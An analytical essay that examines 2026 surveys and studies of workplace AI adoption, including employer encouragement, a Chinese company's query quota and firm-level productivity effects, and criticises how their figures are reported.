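WalkMe surveyed 3,750 people online through a research agency in the first quarter of 2026. Of these, 1,700 were senior leaders and 2,050 were office and hybrid workers, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. About 37% of respondents were in North America. The company doesn't say how the agency found them, so the sample may not represent office workers even in the countries it covers. The sample also leaves out small employers and people who don't work in an office, so it is a poor basis for claims about workers in general.

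WalkMe also has a commercial interest in the results. It belongs to the software company SAP and sells software that guides employees through their other applications. WalkMe concludes in its report that employers already have the AI they need and lack only this kind of software. This interest gives the company a reason to describe ordinary inconvenience as a crisis, though it doesn't make the survey answers false.

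"Eight in ten refuse" misstates the survey in several ways. Doing one task by hand in a month isn't refusal, yet someone who uses AI every morning and writes one difficult email without it belongs to the 54%. According to the full report, only a third of these workers, about 18% of the total, do this repeatedly. The report also describes what they abandoned as "enterprise tools", which could include software with no AI in it.

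WalkMe's other figures show that most of the 54% counted as refusing AI use it regularly. If the 54% who bypassed AI and the 33% who didn't use it don't overlap, as "a further" implies, only 13% of workers used AI and never bypassed it. But WalkMe also reports that over half of workers use AI at least weekly. Workers who never bypassed AI can make up at most 13 points of that half, so at least 37% of all workers, or more than two-thirds of the 54%, both use AI weekly and bypassed it at least once. If the two groups do overlap, adding them together counts some people twice.

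The 33% who haven't used AI are closer to Gallup's non-users, but WalkMe describes them in conflicting ways. Its press release refers to "outright rejection", while its report says of the same third of the workforce, "They're not resisting. They haven't been reached." Lichtenberg's article repeats the report's description near the end, but its headline says the opposite. WalkMe supports neither description with figures on why these people haven't used AI. The survey also doesn't measure refusal of mandates, since it doesn't report how many workers had been told to use AI.

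Lichtenberg also wrote that workers had stopped using AI because they were afraid of what would happen if it worked too well. The report has no figure to support this, and the reasons it does give are mostly practical. Of the workers who had given up on an approved tool, 30% said it didn't understand what they were trying to do, and 29% said they had too little help in using it well. A week later, in *Most of you are rejecting AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) repeated the 80% figure and described these workers as "still holding out", although most of the workers WalkMe counted as bypassing AI still use it every week.

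## What employers do to raise use, and what Gallup's data say about it

Jones wrote in April that executives' efforts to address employees' common concerns "have fallen short". Gallup's data can't show this, because the published results don't cover those efforts. Gallup's 2026 surveys asked employees whether:

- their AI tools fit the systems and processes they use at work
- their manager actively supports the team's use of AI
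- their organization supports experimenting with AI tools
- their organization has clear AI policies
- their organization has communicated a clear plan for integrating AI.

All five questions concern how an employer introduces AI, so the results don't show whether an employer tried to answer a worker's ethical or privacy concerns, or whether the worker's view changed afterwards. A company could publish a clear policy and never speak to an employee who thinks AI companies trained their models on stolen data. Kemp advises leaders to address "both practical and ethical concerns" but gives no figure for how many already do.

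The share of non-users who object to AI on ethical grounds can stay at 43% even when efforts to persuade them work, because people who start using AI are no longer counted as non-users. Suppose a company has 200 non-users, of whom 86 (43%) are ethical objectors. It changes vendors, holds discussions and gives demonstrations, and half of the non-users start using AI, including half of the objectors. Of the 100 remaining non-users, 43 are ethical objectors, which is still 43%. The figure therefore doesn't show that efforts to persuade objectors failed, as Jones may have reasoned.

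A proper test would track the same people's concerns before and after their employer responded, and compare them with the concerns of people whose employer did nothing. Gallup could run one, since it surveys the same panel repeatedly.

A weaker version of Jones's claim holds up better: many employees don't see much support for using AI at all.

### How much support employees see

In May 2026, 36% of employees in organizations that had integrated AI strongly agreed that their manager supports the team's use of it, according to Gallup. The figure in Kemp's *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption*, from 2025, was 28%. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports a four-point rise between the first and second quarters of 2026, so the February figure was probably about 32%.

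Gallup counts only the strongest answer as support, so the other 64% includes employees who agree mildly as well as those whose manager dislikes AI. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 64% of managers are unsupportive. The upward trend in support is more informative than its level.

In August 2026, 26% of all employees said their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. Gallup calls this a "strategy vacuum", but only 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, and many of the other organizations may have nothing to plan. If everyone who reported a plan worked for an organization with AI, the share reporting one in those organizations would be 26/49, or 53%. The share is therefore at most 53%, and at least 47% of employees in organizations with AI did not report a clear plan.

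Makridis also gives 26%, in a paper using data up to the first quarter of 2026. Organizational adoption was 41% then, so the upper limit is 63%. Employers may have been introducing AI faster than they explained it.

*AI's Effect on Workplace Culture* (Meinen and Mulherin) reports a survey of 102 chief human resources officers who take part in a Gallup roundtable. Of these, 78% encourage employees to learn from each other, 62% are creating internal AI champions or centers of expertise, and 57% provide AI training for managers. Half are not confident that their managers can guide employees' use of AI. The sample is small and not random, and these executives have probably thought about the subject more than most. Their efforts seem to go mainly into skills and guidance, which would help employees who feel unprepared more than those who object to AI on principle.

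### What goes with frequent use

Kemp compared frequent AI use among employees who strongly agreed with four of the statements and those who didn't. According to the article, all of these employees worked for organizations that make AI available.

| Statement | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Among those who do not | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI integrates well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% | 33 points |
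| My manager actively supports my team's use of AI | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| My organization supports experimenting with AI tools | 72% | 44% | 28 points |
| My organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

These are large differences. Clear policies have the weakest link with use, perhaps because a clear policy can also be a restrictive one.

The first row doesn't fit Kemp's other figures. If its two groups together made up everyone with access to AI, the share of employees with access who are frequent users would be between 55% and 88%, and it would be as low as 55% only if nobody strongly agreed that the tools fit. But only leaders, at 67%, were above 55%. The other roles ranged from 46% for individual contributors to 52% for managers. If half of the employees with access were individual contributors, about four-fifths of the other half would have to be leaders for the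 overall share to reach 55%.

Gallup therefore probably put the integration question to a narrower group. That group is likely AI users, since people who have never used a tool can't say how well it fits their work. In February, 50% of all employees used AI at all and 28% used it frequently. Frequent users were therefore 56% of users, which is in the right range. If this guess is correct, the 33-point difference separates frequent users from infrequent ones and isn't evidence that better integration turns non-users into users.

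It is also unclear which employees the manager comparison covers. Gallup repeats the 78% and 44% on a later page but describes them as shares of employees in "AI-adopting organizations", which is not the same group as employees who have AI available.

### "9.3 times as likely"

In Gallup's data, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 9.3 times as likely as others to strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done in their organization. Meinen and Mulherin report the underlying percentages as 33% and 4%.

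The ratio is high because only 4% of employees without strong manager support strongly agreed that AI had transformed work. Among those with strong support, 33% did, which is more than 8 times as many. That 29-point difference is smaller than the 34-point difference in frequent use, where 78% is only 1.8 times 44%. The ratio is also much lower for employees who did not strongly agree, who made up 96% of those without strong support and 67% of those with it, a ratio of 1.4.

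This ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the smaller share. Gallup's page of running figures, which uses the May survey, gives 8.7 instead of 9.3. If the larger share stayed at 33%, the smaller one would only have to rise from about 3.5% to 3.8% to produce that drop. The two ratios are practically the same, and the difference doesn't show that manager support became less important in the spring.

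Differences in how people answer surveys may inflate the ratio further. Some respondents choose "strongly agree" readily, while others almost never do. Those who choose it readily will tend to do so for both their manager and AI's effects, which links the two answers even if the two are unrelated in the workplace. This affects the comparison of frequent use less, because employees report how often they use AI on a different kind of scale.

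### What more manager support could achieve

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the possible gain in use. With 36% of employees strongly supported, the share who are frequent users would be

0.36 × 78% + 0.64 × 44% ≈ 56%.

If every employee had strong support, and support explained the whole difference, the share would rise to 78%, a gain of about 22 points. This should be read as an upper limit, because some of the difference surely has other causes. The estimate also combines two surveys that cover different groups. The rates of use are from February and cover employees in organizations that make AI available, while the 36% is from May and covers those in organizations that have integrated AI.

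No employer will get every employee to give the strongest answer about their manager. Raising the share who do from 36% to 50% would be a considerable achievement, and on the same assumptions it would add about 5 percentage points to frequent AI use.

In the spring of 2026, manager support rose four points in one quarter, which should have added about 1.4 points to frequent use in organizations with AI (0.04 × 34). Since 47% of employees worked in such organizations, that would add about 0.6 points across the whole workforce. Frequent use rose by 2 points, so most of the increase must have come from something else, such as more employers introducing AI or people finding better uses for it.

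### Does support lead to use, or use to support?

Gallup calls manager support "the strongest driver" of widespread adoption. "Driver" implies a cause, but a single survey can't rule out at least two other explanations.

Employees' use of AI could lead their managers to support it. An employee who uses AI every day has reasons to discuss it with their manager, and a manager whose team has found good uses for AI has reason to support them. An employee who ignores AI may never notice the same manager's encouragement.

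The kind of job could also explain both managers' encouragement and employees' AI use. Managers of programmers are likely to encourage AI use, and programmers are likely to use AI whatever their manager does. Kemp's comparisons don't adjust for occupation, industry or rank, all of which are strongly linked to use.

Makridis used data from Gallup's panel to compare employees of similar age, education and other personal characteristics. Those who said their organization had communicated a clear AI plan were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than those who didn't. Once the analysis accounted for whether employees reported a plan, most other workplace practices, such as respect and concern for wellbeing, no longer had a clear link with use, though trust in leadership still had a small one.

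The 27 points may still overstate the effect of a plan. The main estimate doesn't adjust for occupation, and it relies on employees' beliefs about whether their employer has a plan. College graduates were about 10 points more likely than others to report a clear plan, and full-time workers 5 to 9 points more likely than part-timers. Some of these people must work for the same companies, so the gaps may partly reflect different perceptions of the same plan, or plans that reach only some of the staff. Employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were also more likely to report a plan. Makridis infers that people judge whether there is a strategy more from everyday conversations with their manager than from official announcements. That seems plausible, and if so, a memo to all staff would probably have an effect much smaller than 27 points.

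Makridis also has a simple model of why a plan might matter. A worker chooses what share of tasks, *a*, to do with AI, weighing the benefit against the cost of experimenting. In the version with a worked solution, the best choice is

*a* = θ × (α + βE + γSE),

up to a maximum of 1. Here E is the employer's investment in fitting AI into the work, S is how clearly managers communicate about AI, and θ is how safe employees feel to make mistakes. The other letters are constants. Since S appears only multiplied by E, clear communication raises use only if the employer has also invested in making AI fit the work. An announcement with nothing behind it has no effect. This is an assumption of the model and not something Makridis found, as Gallup's data measure E only partly. But it is a sensible warning against treating the four conditions in Kemp's table as separate levers.

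Gallup sells management advice, so it has a commercial interest in the explanation that management practices raise AI use. Its page on AI and productivity ends with an offer to help leaders "strengthen the management practices" that support AI use. Makridis works for Gallup too, though the paper openly discusses selection and reverse causation. Gallup's interest doesn't make the percentages wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from researchers who don't sell management advice.

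### Encouragement in the United States and Europe

For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. In the January and February 2026 round, which had about 3,000 respondents per country, 43% of American workers and 32% of European workers used generative AI for their jobs. The survey also asked whether employers encouraged AI use, provided AI tools, or trained people to use them.

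Employer encouragement was the best predictor of AI use. Among workers whose employer provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if the employer didn't. Providing tools was a weaker predictor. Among workers with no encouragement or training, 21% of those with tools used AI, compared with 10% of those without. Training didn't predict higher use once the analysis accounted for encouragement and tools.

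These comparisons adjust for country, age, education, gender, occupation, industry and firm size, so they control for job type much better than Gallup's do. They don't address reverse causation, and one result suggests that it matters. Personal characteristics, job and firm size together accounted for 16% to 19% of the variation in who uses AI. Adding the single question on encouragement raised this to between 42% and 47%. Answers to that question probably partly reflect use itself, because people who use AI at work know what their employer thinks about it. It would be surprising if encouragement mattered more than all the features of a person's job combined.

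Encouragement also accounts for most of the gap in AI use between American and European workers, which averaged 10.9 percentage points in the pooled surveys. Before Bick and colleagues included encouragement, differences in the workforce and in the mix of firms accounted for 55% of the gap. Once they included it, encouragement alone accounted for 80%, including part of what they had attributed to those other differences. Their decomposition calculates how much smaller the gap would be if European workers had American levels of each characteristic and the links with use stayed the same. It doesn't show what would happen if European employers began encouraging AI use.

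Bick and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), an official summary for the conference where they presented the paper, makes the stronger, causal claim that management practices drove most of the gap.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study based on a European survey of working conditions, instead suggests that workers' skills, the amount of abstract work in their jobs and their say in workplace decisions influence whether they adopt AI. This is consistent with German data in which Arntz and colleagues found that workers often start using AI informally, on their own initiative. Both accounts can be right, because staff who have a say may start using AI themselves and then get their employer to support it, which a survey would record as encouragement.

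The American figures in *Mind the Gap* are further evidence that employees get little support. In early 2026, 42% of American employees had both encouragement and tools, but 44% had no encouragement, tools or training. In France and Italy, about 70% had none of the three.

### Danish workplaces with and without initiatives

Some of the most detailed evidence on employers' efforts to raise AI use comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers, and compared workers of the same occupation and gender who had similar age and experience.

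| Employer's initiative | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 7% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% | – |
| Training only | 69% | – |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Encouragement is again more strongly associated with AI use than tools and training are. It is also by far the cheapest of the three, since an employer can encourage people to use a free chatbot. Among employees who are encouraged to use AI, the share who have ever used it at work is 17 percentage points higher where the employer also provides a company chatbot and training, and the share who use it daily is 10 points higher.

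The result for training seems to conflict with *Mind the Gap*, where training made no difference. Different measures of AI use probably explain much of the conflict. The Danish figure counts anyone who has ever used a chatbot at work, including an employee who tried one during a training course. Bick and colleagues asked whether people use AI for their job, and someone who took the course and never returned to the tool would presumably say no. Danish employers may also offer training for a different purpose. Humlum and Vestergaard found that trained workers were more likely to have tasks such as checking AI use for ethics and compliance, and they suggest that some courses aim more to prevent misuse than to increase use.

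Humlum and Vestergaard also test some of the alternative explanations. Their results hold when they adjust for the firm's age, size and productivity, and for the detailed mix of tasks each worker does. The results also hold when they measure an employer's encouragement by coworkers' answers instead of the worker's own, which largely rules out the possibility that users just notice encouragement more. Observable features of firms explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, so employers that encourage AI look much like those that don't.

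They could still differ in ways that official records don't show. Enthusiastic employees may persuade management to encourage AI, and their coworkers would then report that encouragement accurately. Humlum and Vestergaard call their comparison descriptive, but it is still better evidence than Gallup's figures that encouragement raises use, though probably by less than the full 35 points between 41% and 76%.

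In late 2024, when the tools were much weaker than they are now, four in ten workers had used a chatbot at work with no initiative from their employer (first row of the table). Lichtenberg cites an MIT study in which employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without approval. Some of the use that seems to result from a rollout would therefore have happened anyway. But even with all three initiatives, 72% of the Danish workers didn't use a chatbot every day.

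### What happened when researchers informed workers

An experiment can avoid these problems by giving something to only some workers, regardless of how keen they are. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, included one in an earlier survey of 100,000 Danish workers in the same 11 occupations. They told some workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for their jobs. The information changed workers' beliefs about ChatGPT and their intentions to use it, but had little effect on whether they used it.

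Of the evidence here, this comes closest to a direct test of an employer answering a concern, in this case doubt that AI can help. It suggests that convincing workers is not enough to raise use. Workers in the survey often named employers' restrictions and the need for training as obstacles, and facts about ChatGPT remove neither. But the information came from researchers, and a manager who could also change the rules or set aside time to learn might get a better result.

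In a second experiment, Dillon and colleagues offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly chosen workers. Humlum and Vestergaard cite its finding that the firm people worked for was a key factor in whether they took up the offer. Differences in access can't explain this, since every worker compared had been offered Copilot. The experiment didn't randomize what the firms did, so it can't show whether encouragement, training or the nature of the work made the difference.

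### Mandates and usage targets

Some employers do more than encourage workers to use AI. Shopify, an e-commerce company, announced in 2025 that it now expected employees to use AI as a baseline. Other firms track how much each person uses AI, consider that use in performance reviews or set a minimum. Few of the workers SurveyMonkey surveyed wanted AI to be required.

The most detailed measurements of a mandate come from a Chinese medical-device company. Gong, Hou and colleagues (*When Less Is More*, 2026) obtained the full text and time of every query its employees sent to an internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production on 1 March 2025. The assistant could, for example, help a salesperson prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, but by the end of March only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

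On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning the first time, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The share of employees who had ever used the assistant reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The order applied to the whole company at once, so there is no comparison group, but the rise was so sudden that the order very likely caused most of it. After three months, about four in ten employees had still never submitted a query, despite the fines.

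Much of the new use was for show. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Many queries came in the last days before the deadline. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of all queries as repeated or unrelated to work. The true share could be higher, because they counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same person that month, which leaves out reworded repeats.

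In July, after complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters halved it to 100. The instruction went out as a memo, and branches read it differently. Nineteen adopted the new target immediately, others did so later, and 15 kept the old one until at least December. This accident made a fairly good experiment possible. Gong and colleagues estimated

queries = employee's usual level + effect of the month + β × lower target,

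where the last term applies only in months when the employee's branch had the lower target. The coefficient β measures how much employees' queries changed after their branch switched, relative to employees in branches that hadn't.

| Effect of halving the target | Change per employee per month |
| --- | --- |
| All queries | −28.7 (about 30%) |
| Repeated or unrelated to work | −26.0 |
| Not repeated and related to work | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |
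| Sales, for sales staff | +7% |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeated or had nothing to do with work. Useful queries also fell slightly, though this could be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 useful queries a month to a gain of about 6, so the lower target may have reduced worthwhile use somewhat.

The rise in sales is harder to believe at its full size. The estimate is based on just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and its confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 13%. If a query takes two minutes, 29 fewer of them would free about an hour a month, which is less than 1% of working time. The end-of-month rush may have hurt sales more than the total time suggests, if salespeople were filling their quota when they should have been closing deals. Branches that acted quickly on the memo might also have made other improvements. Sales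 in the two groups of branches followed similar paths before the switch, which is evidence against a long-standing difference between them but doesn't rule out a new one.

These results come from one company, whose assistant was built for its own documents and whose management set the target without looking at what people asked. They still suggest that a mandate gets people to try AI but does little to get them to use it well. Employees in branches with the lower target were no less likely to try the assistant, so the company could probably have started with a target of 100 queries and got much of the same benefit.

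A target also makes usage figures less reliable for executives. In the company's own count, a repeated question counted the same as a useful one, and a dashboard of active users would have the same flaw. Gallup's measure has the opposite problem, because an employee who rushed through 200 queries on the last two days of the month would probably count as an infrequent user.

Gallup now advises employers to build AI into performance conversations and to tell employees how managers will evaluate its use. If managers judge use by how often people open the tool, employers can expect some of the behavior that Gong and colleagues found. Gallup also suggests that managers ask employees where AI helps and where it creates confusion. Those answers are harder to fake than a query count, and they let employees explain when they have a good reason not to use AI for a task.

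## What AI use has yielded for workers and companies

In April, Semafor's Jones connected the small returns from AI to low use, writing that AI can transform a business only when people use it. That is true, but a company whose employees all use AI could still gain little if, for example, they use it only for small tasks.

Gallup asks employees whose organizations have integrated AI how it affects their productivity and whether it has transformed how work gets done. Kemp reported the February 2026 answers, and Gallup lists the May answers on its page of running figures.

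| Employees in organizations that have integrated AI | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI has had a positive effect on their productivity | 65% | 65% |
| The effect has been extremely positive | 16% | 17% |
| Strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done | about 10% | 14% |

The share of employees in AI-adopting organizations who report a gain stayed at 65%, while organizational adoption rose from 41% to 47%. The share of all US employees who work in such organizations and report a gain therefore rose from about 27% to 31%. The increase in the share who see a transformation is probably real too, since a change of about 1.5 points would exceed the margin of error for groups this large.

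Neither question measures the size of the gain. In February, 49 of the 65 percentage points came from people who called the effect only somewhat positive, which could mean a gain of ten minutes a week or an hour a day.

### Correcting the 65% and the 21%

The 65% figure covers all employees in organizations that have adopted AI, but Jones applied it only to those who use AI. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, made a bigger mistake with a headline that applied the figure to all US workers.

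O'Brien and Sanders report that about seven in ten leaders who use AI at least a few times a year say it has made them more efficient, compared with just over half of individual contributors. The rate for all users is therefore probably around 60%. This is lower than the 65%, which is odd because the 65% seems to include people who never use AI. One likely reason is that the figures for users include people whose employers have not integrated AI, and who may get less out of it. Some non-users may also have skipped the question.

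The 21% that Jones called "transformational" takes more tracing, since Kemp's only 21% is about leaders' own productivity. Two other articles help. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that 21% said AI was transforming how work "gets done", which is close to Gallup's own wording. *AI at Work, Quantified*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 31% of employees in organizations with AI said it had changed how they worked. The numbers fit together if 21% agreed with Gallup's statement and about 10% strongly agreed:

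21% + 10% = 31%.

If so, Jones left out the employees who strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organization. The correct version would be that about three in ten employees of adopting organizations agree, including the one in ten who strongly agree. This is a reconstruction, and Tom's Hardware is not a very reliable source, since it gives another of Gallup's figures as 12% instead of 17%. But the reconstruction explains all three numbers, whereas the leaders' 21% would leave the 31% unexplained.

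### Which employees report gains

Among people who use AI, 21% of leaders call its effect on their productivity extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors. Gallup says this gap has widened over time. Kemp attributes the gap to leaders having more exposure to AI and clearer uses for it. Leaders may also rate AI generously because many of them helped choose it.

O'Brien and Sanders write that about six in ten AI users in managerial, health care and technology roles report a gain, compared with 45% in service jobs. Kemp reports that office and administrative support workers are also more likely than others to say AI has had little or negative effect. Many of them work at a desk all day, so desk work alone does not ensure that AI helps.

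The largest differences are between people who use AI for a few purposes and people who use it for many. The middle column below gives Kemp's figures from the second quarter of 2026, and the last column gives the results of a simple model.

| Number of work purposes | Report a positive effect | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One or two | 45% | 33–56% |
| Three or four | 66% | 70–80% |
| Five or six | 78% | 87–91% |
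| Seven or more | 90% | 94% or more |

Kemp warns that this does not prove that adding uses would increase AI's impact. People who find AI valuable may look for more ways to use it, and some jobs offer more opportunities than others.

Even if the relationship is causal, it may only mean that people who try more things are more likely to find one that works. The model assumes that each purpose has a one-in-three chance of producing a noticeable gain, independently of the others. The chance of at least one gain from *n* purposes is then

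1 − (2/3)ⁿ.

The real figures rise more slowly than this, so there is no sign that uses reinforce each other. An employer who persuades people to add a sixth use can probably expect less from it than from the first.

Kemp also found differences between applications. Of the people who use AI for coding or for automation, 77% report a positive effect, as do 76% of those who use it for slides and 75% of those who use it for data analysis. The figures are lower for the two most common uses, writing (68%) and search (65%). These differences may come from the number of purposes people use AI for, so they are not a clear reason to steer employees toward specialized tools. People who use AI for coding probably use it for other things as well, and their 77% is almost the same as the 78% for anyone with five or six purposes. Comparing people who use AI for the same number of purposes would show whether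 the application itself matters.

### How much time AI saves

Gallup asked frequent AI users in late 2026 how their working time had changed. They reported spending less time searching and writing, but most had noticed no difference in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). These answers fit the most common uses of AI and also suggest a limit on the gains. If an analyst drafts a report in half the time but the same three people still take a week to approve it, the client gets it only slightly sooner.

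Lazer and colleagues found that a third of all workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them at least an hour a week. More than half of the total saving comes from the 9% of workers who say AI saves them eight hours or more. Workers with more education, higher incomes or more senior jobs report saving much more time than others.

These shares imply a minimum average. If the 9% save exactly eight hours each and the other 24% exactly one, the average over all workers is

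0.09 × 8 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.96 hours a week,

or about 58 minutes. That is close to the 53 minutes in the GenAI Adoption Tracker, though the true average in this survey must be higher. Most of the total depends on people who say that AI saves them at least a fifth of a full-time week. Some programmers probably do save that much, but a few exaggerated answers in this group would change the average more than many errors among everyone else.

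The distribution also shows why the number of users is a poor guide to returns. About 45% of workers use AI at least monthly, but more than a quarter of these users save less than an hour a week, so an employer could add many users like them without noticing a benefit.

### "Firm Data on AI"

The broadest evidence from companies comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but about nine in ten executives report no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm in the past three years.

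*Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a survey of chief executives, chief financial officers and senior finance managers. Teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026. AI use was highest in the United States (78% of firms) and lowest in Australia (59%). The most common application was generating text, at 41% of firms. Larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI.

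The researchers also surveyed about 3,000 American employees, whose expectations differ from those of executives:

| Effect of AI on the respondent's firm | Labor productivity | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All executives, past three years | +0.29% on average | no effect at over 90% of firms |
| All executives, next three years | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US executives, next three years | +2.3% | −1.2% |
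| US employees, next three years | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Executives expect about two-thirds of the job reductions to come from hiring fewer people. They expect output to rise by about 0.8%, roughly the productivity gain minus the reduction in jobs.

News reports give different figures for this survey partly because the paper changed. In the first version, released in February, Yotzov and colleagues reported that "over 80%" of firms had seen no impact on either employment or productivity. The figure in the revised version is nine in ten. For productivity alone, the figure in the NBER summary is 89%.

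The 89% of firms that report no effect on productivity may include some that don't use AI. Even so, the 11% that report an effect can be at most 16% (11/69) of the firms that use AI. At least 84% of firms with AI have therefore seen no effect, so low adoption by firms can't be the main reason for the small returns.

Executives could easily miss a small gain, however. If AI raised a firm's output per worker by half a percent, ordinary changes in prices and orders would hide it. The three-year window also begins in late 2022, when few firms had real AI tools. Reports of "no effect" are best read as meaning that executives didn't see one.

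Executives' answers may also depend on how researchers ask. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed American executives at about the same time and found an average reported productivity gain of 1.8% for 2025 alone, six times the average that Yotzov and colleagues found for three years in four countries. American firms' better performance might explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. Executives in the four-country survey also expect nearly five times the gain over the next three years that they reported for the past three. These forecasts deserve even more caution, because the survey contains no evidence that executives can predict this well.

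### MIT's 95% and McKinsey's 37%

In an MIT study, 95% of organizations had seen no measurable impact on profits from roughly $40 billion of investment in AI. Gallup cites the study in the opening letter of *2026年全球职场状况报告* (2026), its annual report on workplaces around the world.

The study is *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. It draws on a review of over 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations, and questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. This is a reasonable way to learn how AI projects go wrong but a poor way to estimate a national percentage, because people at a conference are not a random sample and the study relied on what interviewees said instead of company accounts.

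The 95% also comes from a narrower result about AI tools built for a specific business task. Among organizations, 60% had looked into such a tool, 20% had started a pilot, and 5% had put one into production with a measurable benefit. The other 95% therefore includes organizations that never tried one. Of those that ran a pilot, 25% (5/20) succeeded and 75% failed. Far more organizations, nearly 40%, had deployed general-purpose chatbots, though according to the study these mainly help individuals.

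A company that gives its staff a chatbot and never tries to measure the result will also count among the 95%, even if everyone works faster. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its study recommends agents that learn and remember as the solution. The interviews may still be useful, but the 95% shouldn't count as an estimate of how many companies gain nothing from AI.

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) gives a much higher success rate, with 37% of surveyed companies reporting some effect of AI on operating profit. Any effect counted, however small, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

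Trends are more useful than levels for judging whether low use keeps companies from profiting from AI. The share of US employees who use AI frequently rose from 23% to 32% in the year to August 2026, according to Gallup, while the share of companies that profit from it stayed flat at 37% in McKinsey's survey. If low use were the obstacle, one would expect both shares to have grown. The comparison is loose, because McKinsey surveys companies in many countries and those already profiting may have gained more than before, but it is some evidence against blaming low use.

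### Disruption, hiring and layoffs

If AI made companies much more productive, they might reorganize, grow, or do the same work with fewer people. Kemp's February figures show more of all three in organizations with AI:

| Reported by employees | Organizations with AI | Organizations without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disruptive change to a large or very large extent in the past year | 27% | 17% |
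| Hiring and expanding | 34% | 28% |
| Letting people go and shrinking | 23% | 16% |

Expansion exceeds reduction by 11 points in one column and 12 in the other. Organizations with AI appear to change their staffing more in both directions.

The pattern differs among employers with at least 10,000 people. In those with AI, 33% of employees report staff reductions and 30% report expansion, compared with 23% and 36% in those without it. This is the best hint in Gallup's data that AI reduces jobs, but the large employers with AI probably include more technology companies and banks, and those without it more hospitals and shops. Employment in those industries could have changed differently for reasons unrelated to AI.

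Gallup did not ask in these questions whether AI caused the change. Over 90% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* saw no effect of AI on employment, so most of the layoffs and hiring in Gallup's table probably have other causes. Companies that change a lot may simply be more likely to adopt AI.

Employees are divided on how AI has affected workplace culture. Gallup reports that 24% say their organization's culture has improved and 25% say it has worsened. Productivity figures don't capture this kind of dissatisfaction, at least until people start to quit.

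### Small compared with what?

Ordinary employers spend far less on AI than the hundreds of billions that technology companies spend on data centers, and some of the returns look small only because people compare them with that larger sum. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend roughly $260 to $360 per employee on AI in 2026. If an employee produces $100,000 of output a year, a gain of 0.29% is worth $290. By this crude estimate, the typical employer may be roughly breaking even, and its returns are small because it invests little.

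That doesn't explain why employees report so much more than executives do. AI saves time equal to 2.2% of US work hours, according to the GenAI Adoption Tracker. If people had used all that time to produce more, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher, not 0.29%.

### Too few users, or too little use

The gain in output per worker is roughly

*u* × *s* × *c*,

where *u* is the share of workers who use AI, *s* is the share of their hours that it saves them, and *c* is the share of the saved time that becomes extra output. In the tracker, *u* is 39% and *s* is about 5.6%, which gives the 2.2%. To get from there to the executives' 0.29%, *c* would have to be about 13%.

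If every worker used AI and saved as much time as current users, the gain would rise from 0.29% to about 0.7% (5.6% × 13%). Low use could therefore be keeping returns from being two and a half times as large, but even then they would be below 1%. This estimate is generous because many non-users have jobs in which AI would save less time. The 13% is also only a rough guide, since it combines an American survey with a four-country survey from a different date. Still, turning more of the saved time into output could increase the gain more than adding users.

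Light use also limits what companies can gain from AI. The American employees in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, and the executives for about 1.5. That is too little to expect a 10% rise in productivity, but it would be enough for the 1.4% rise that executives forecast. A 1.4% rise amounts to about 34 minutes of a 40-hour week, which is less than employees already report saving.

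### Gains that companies do not see

Kemp attributes the difference between employees and firms to many organizations not having redesigned their work around AI. The November answers support this to some extent, since frequent users search and write faster but mostly collaborate as before. Gallup's transformation figure is weaker evidence, because few people would say AI had transformed their work if it had little effect for some other reason. A good test would compare similar companies that did and didn't redesign their work after giving staff the same tools. Gallup hasn't published such a comparison, and its global report instead identifies managers as the missing factor.

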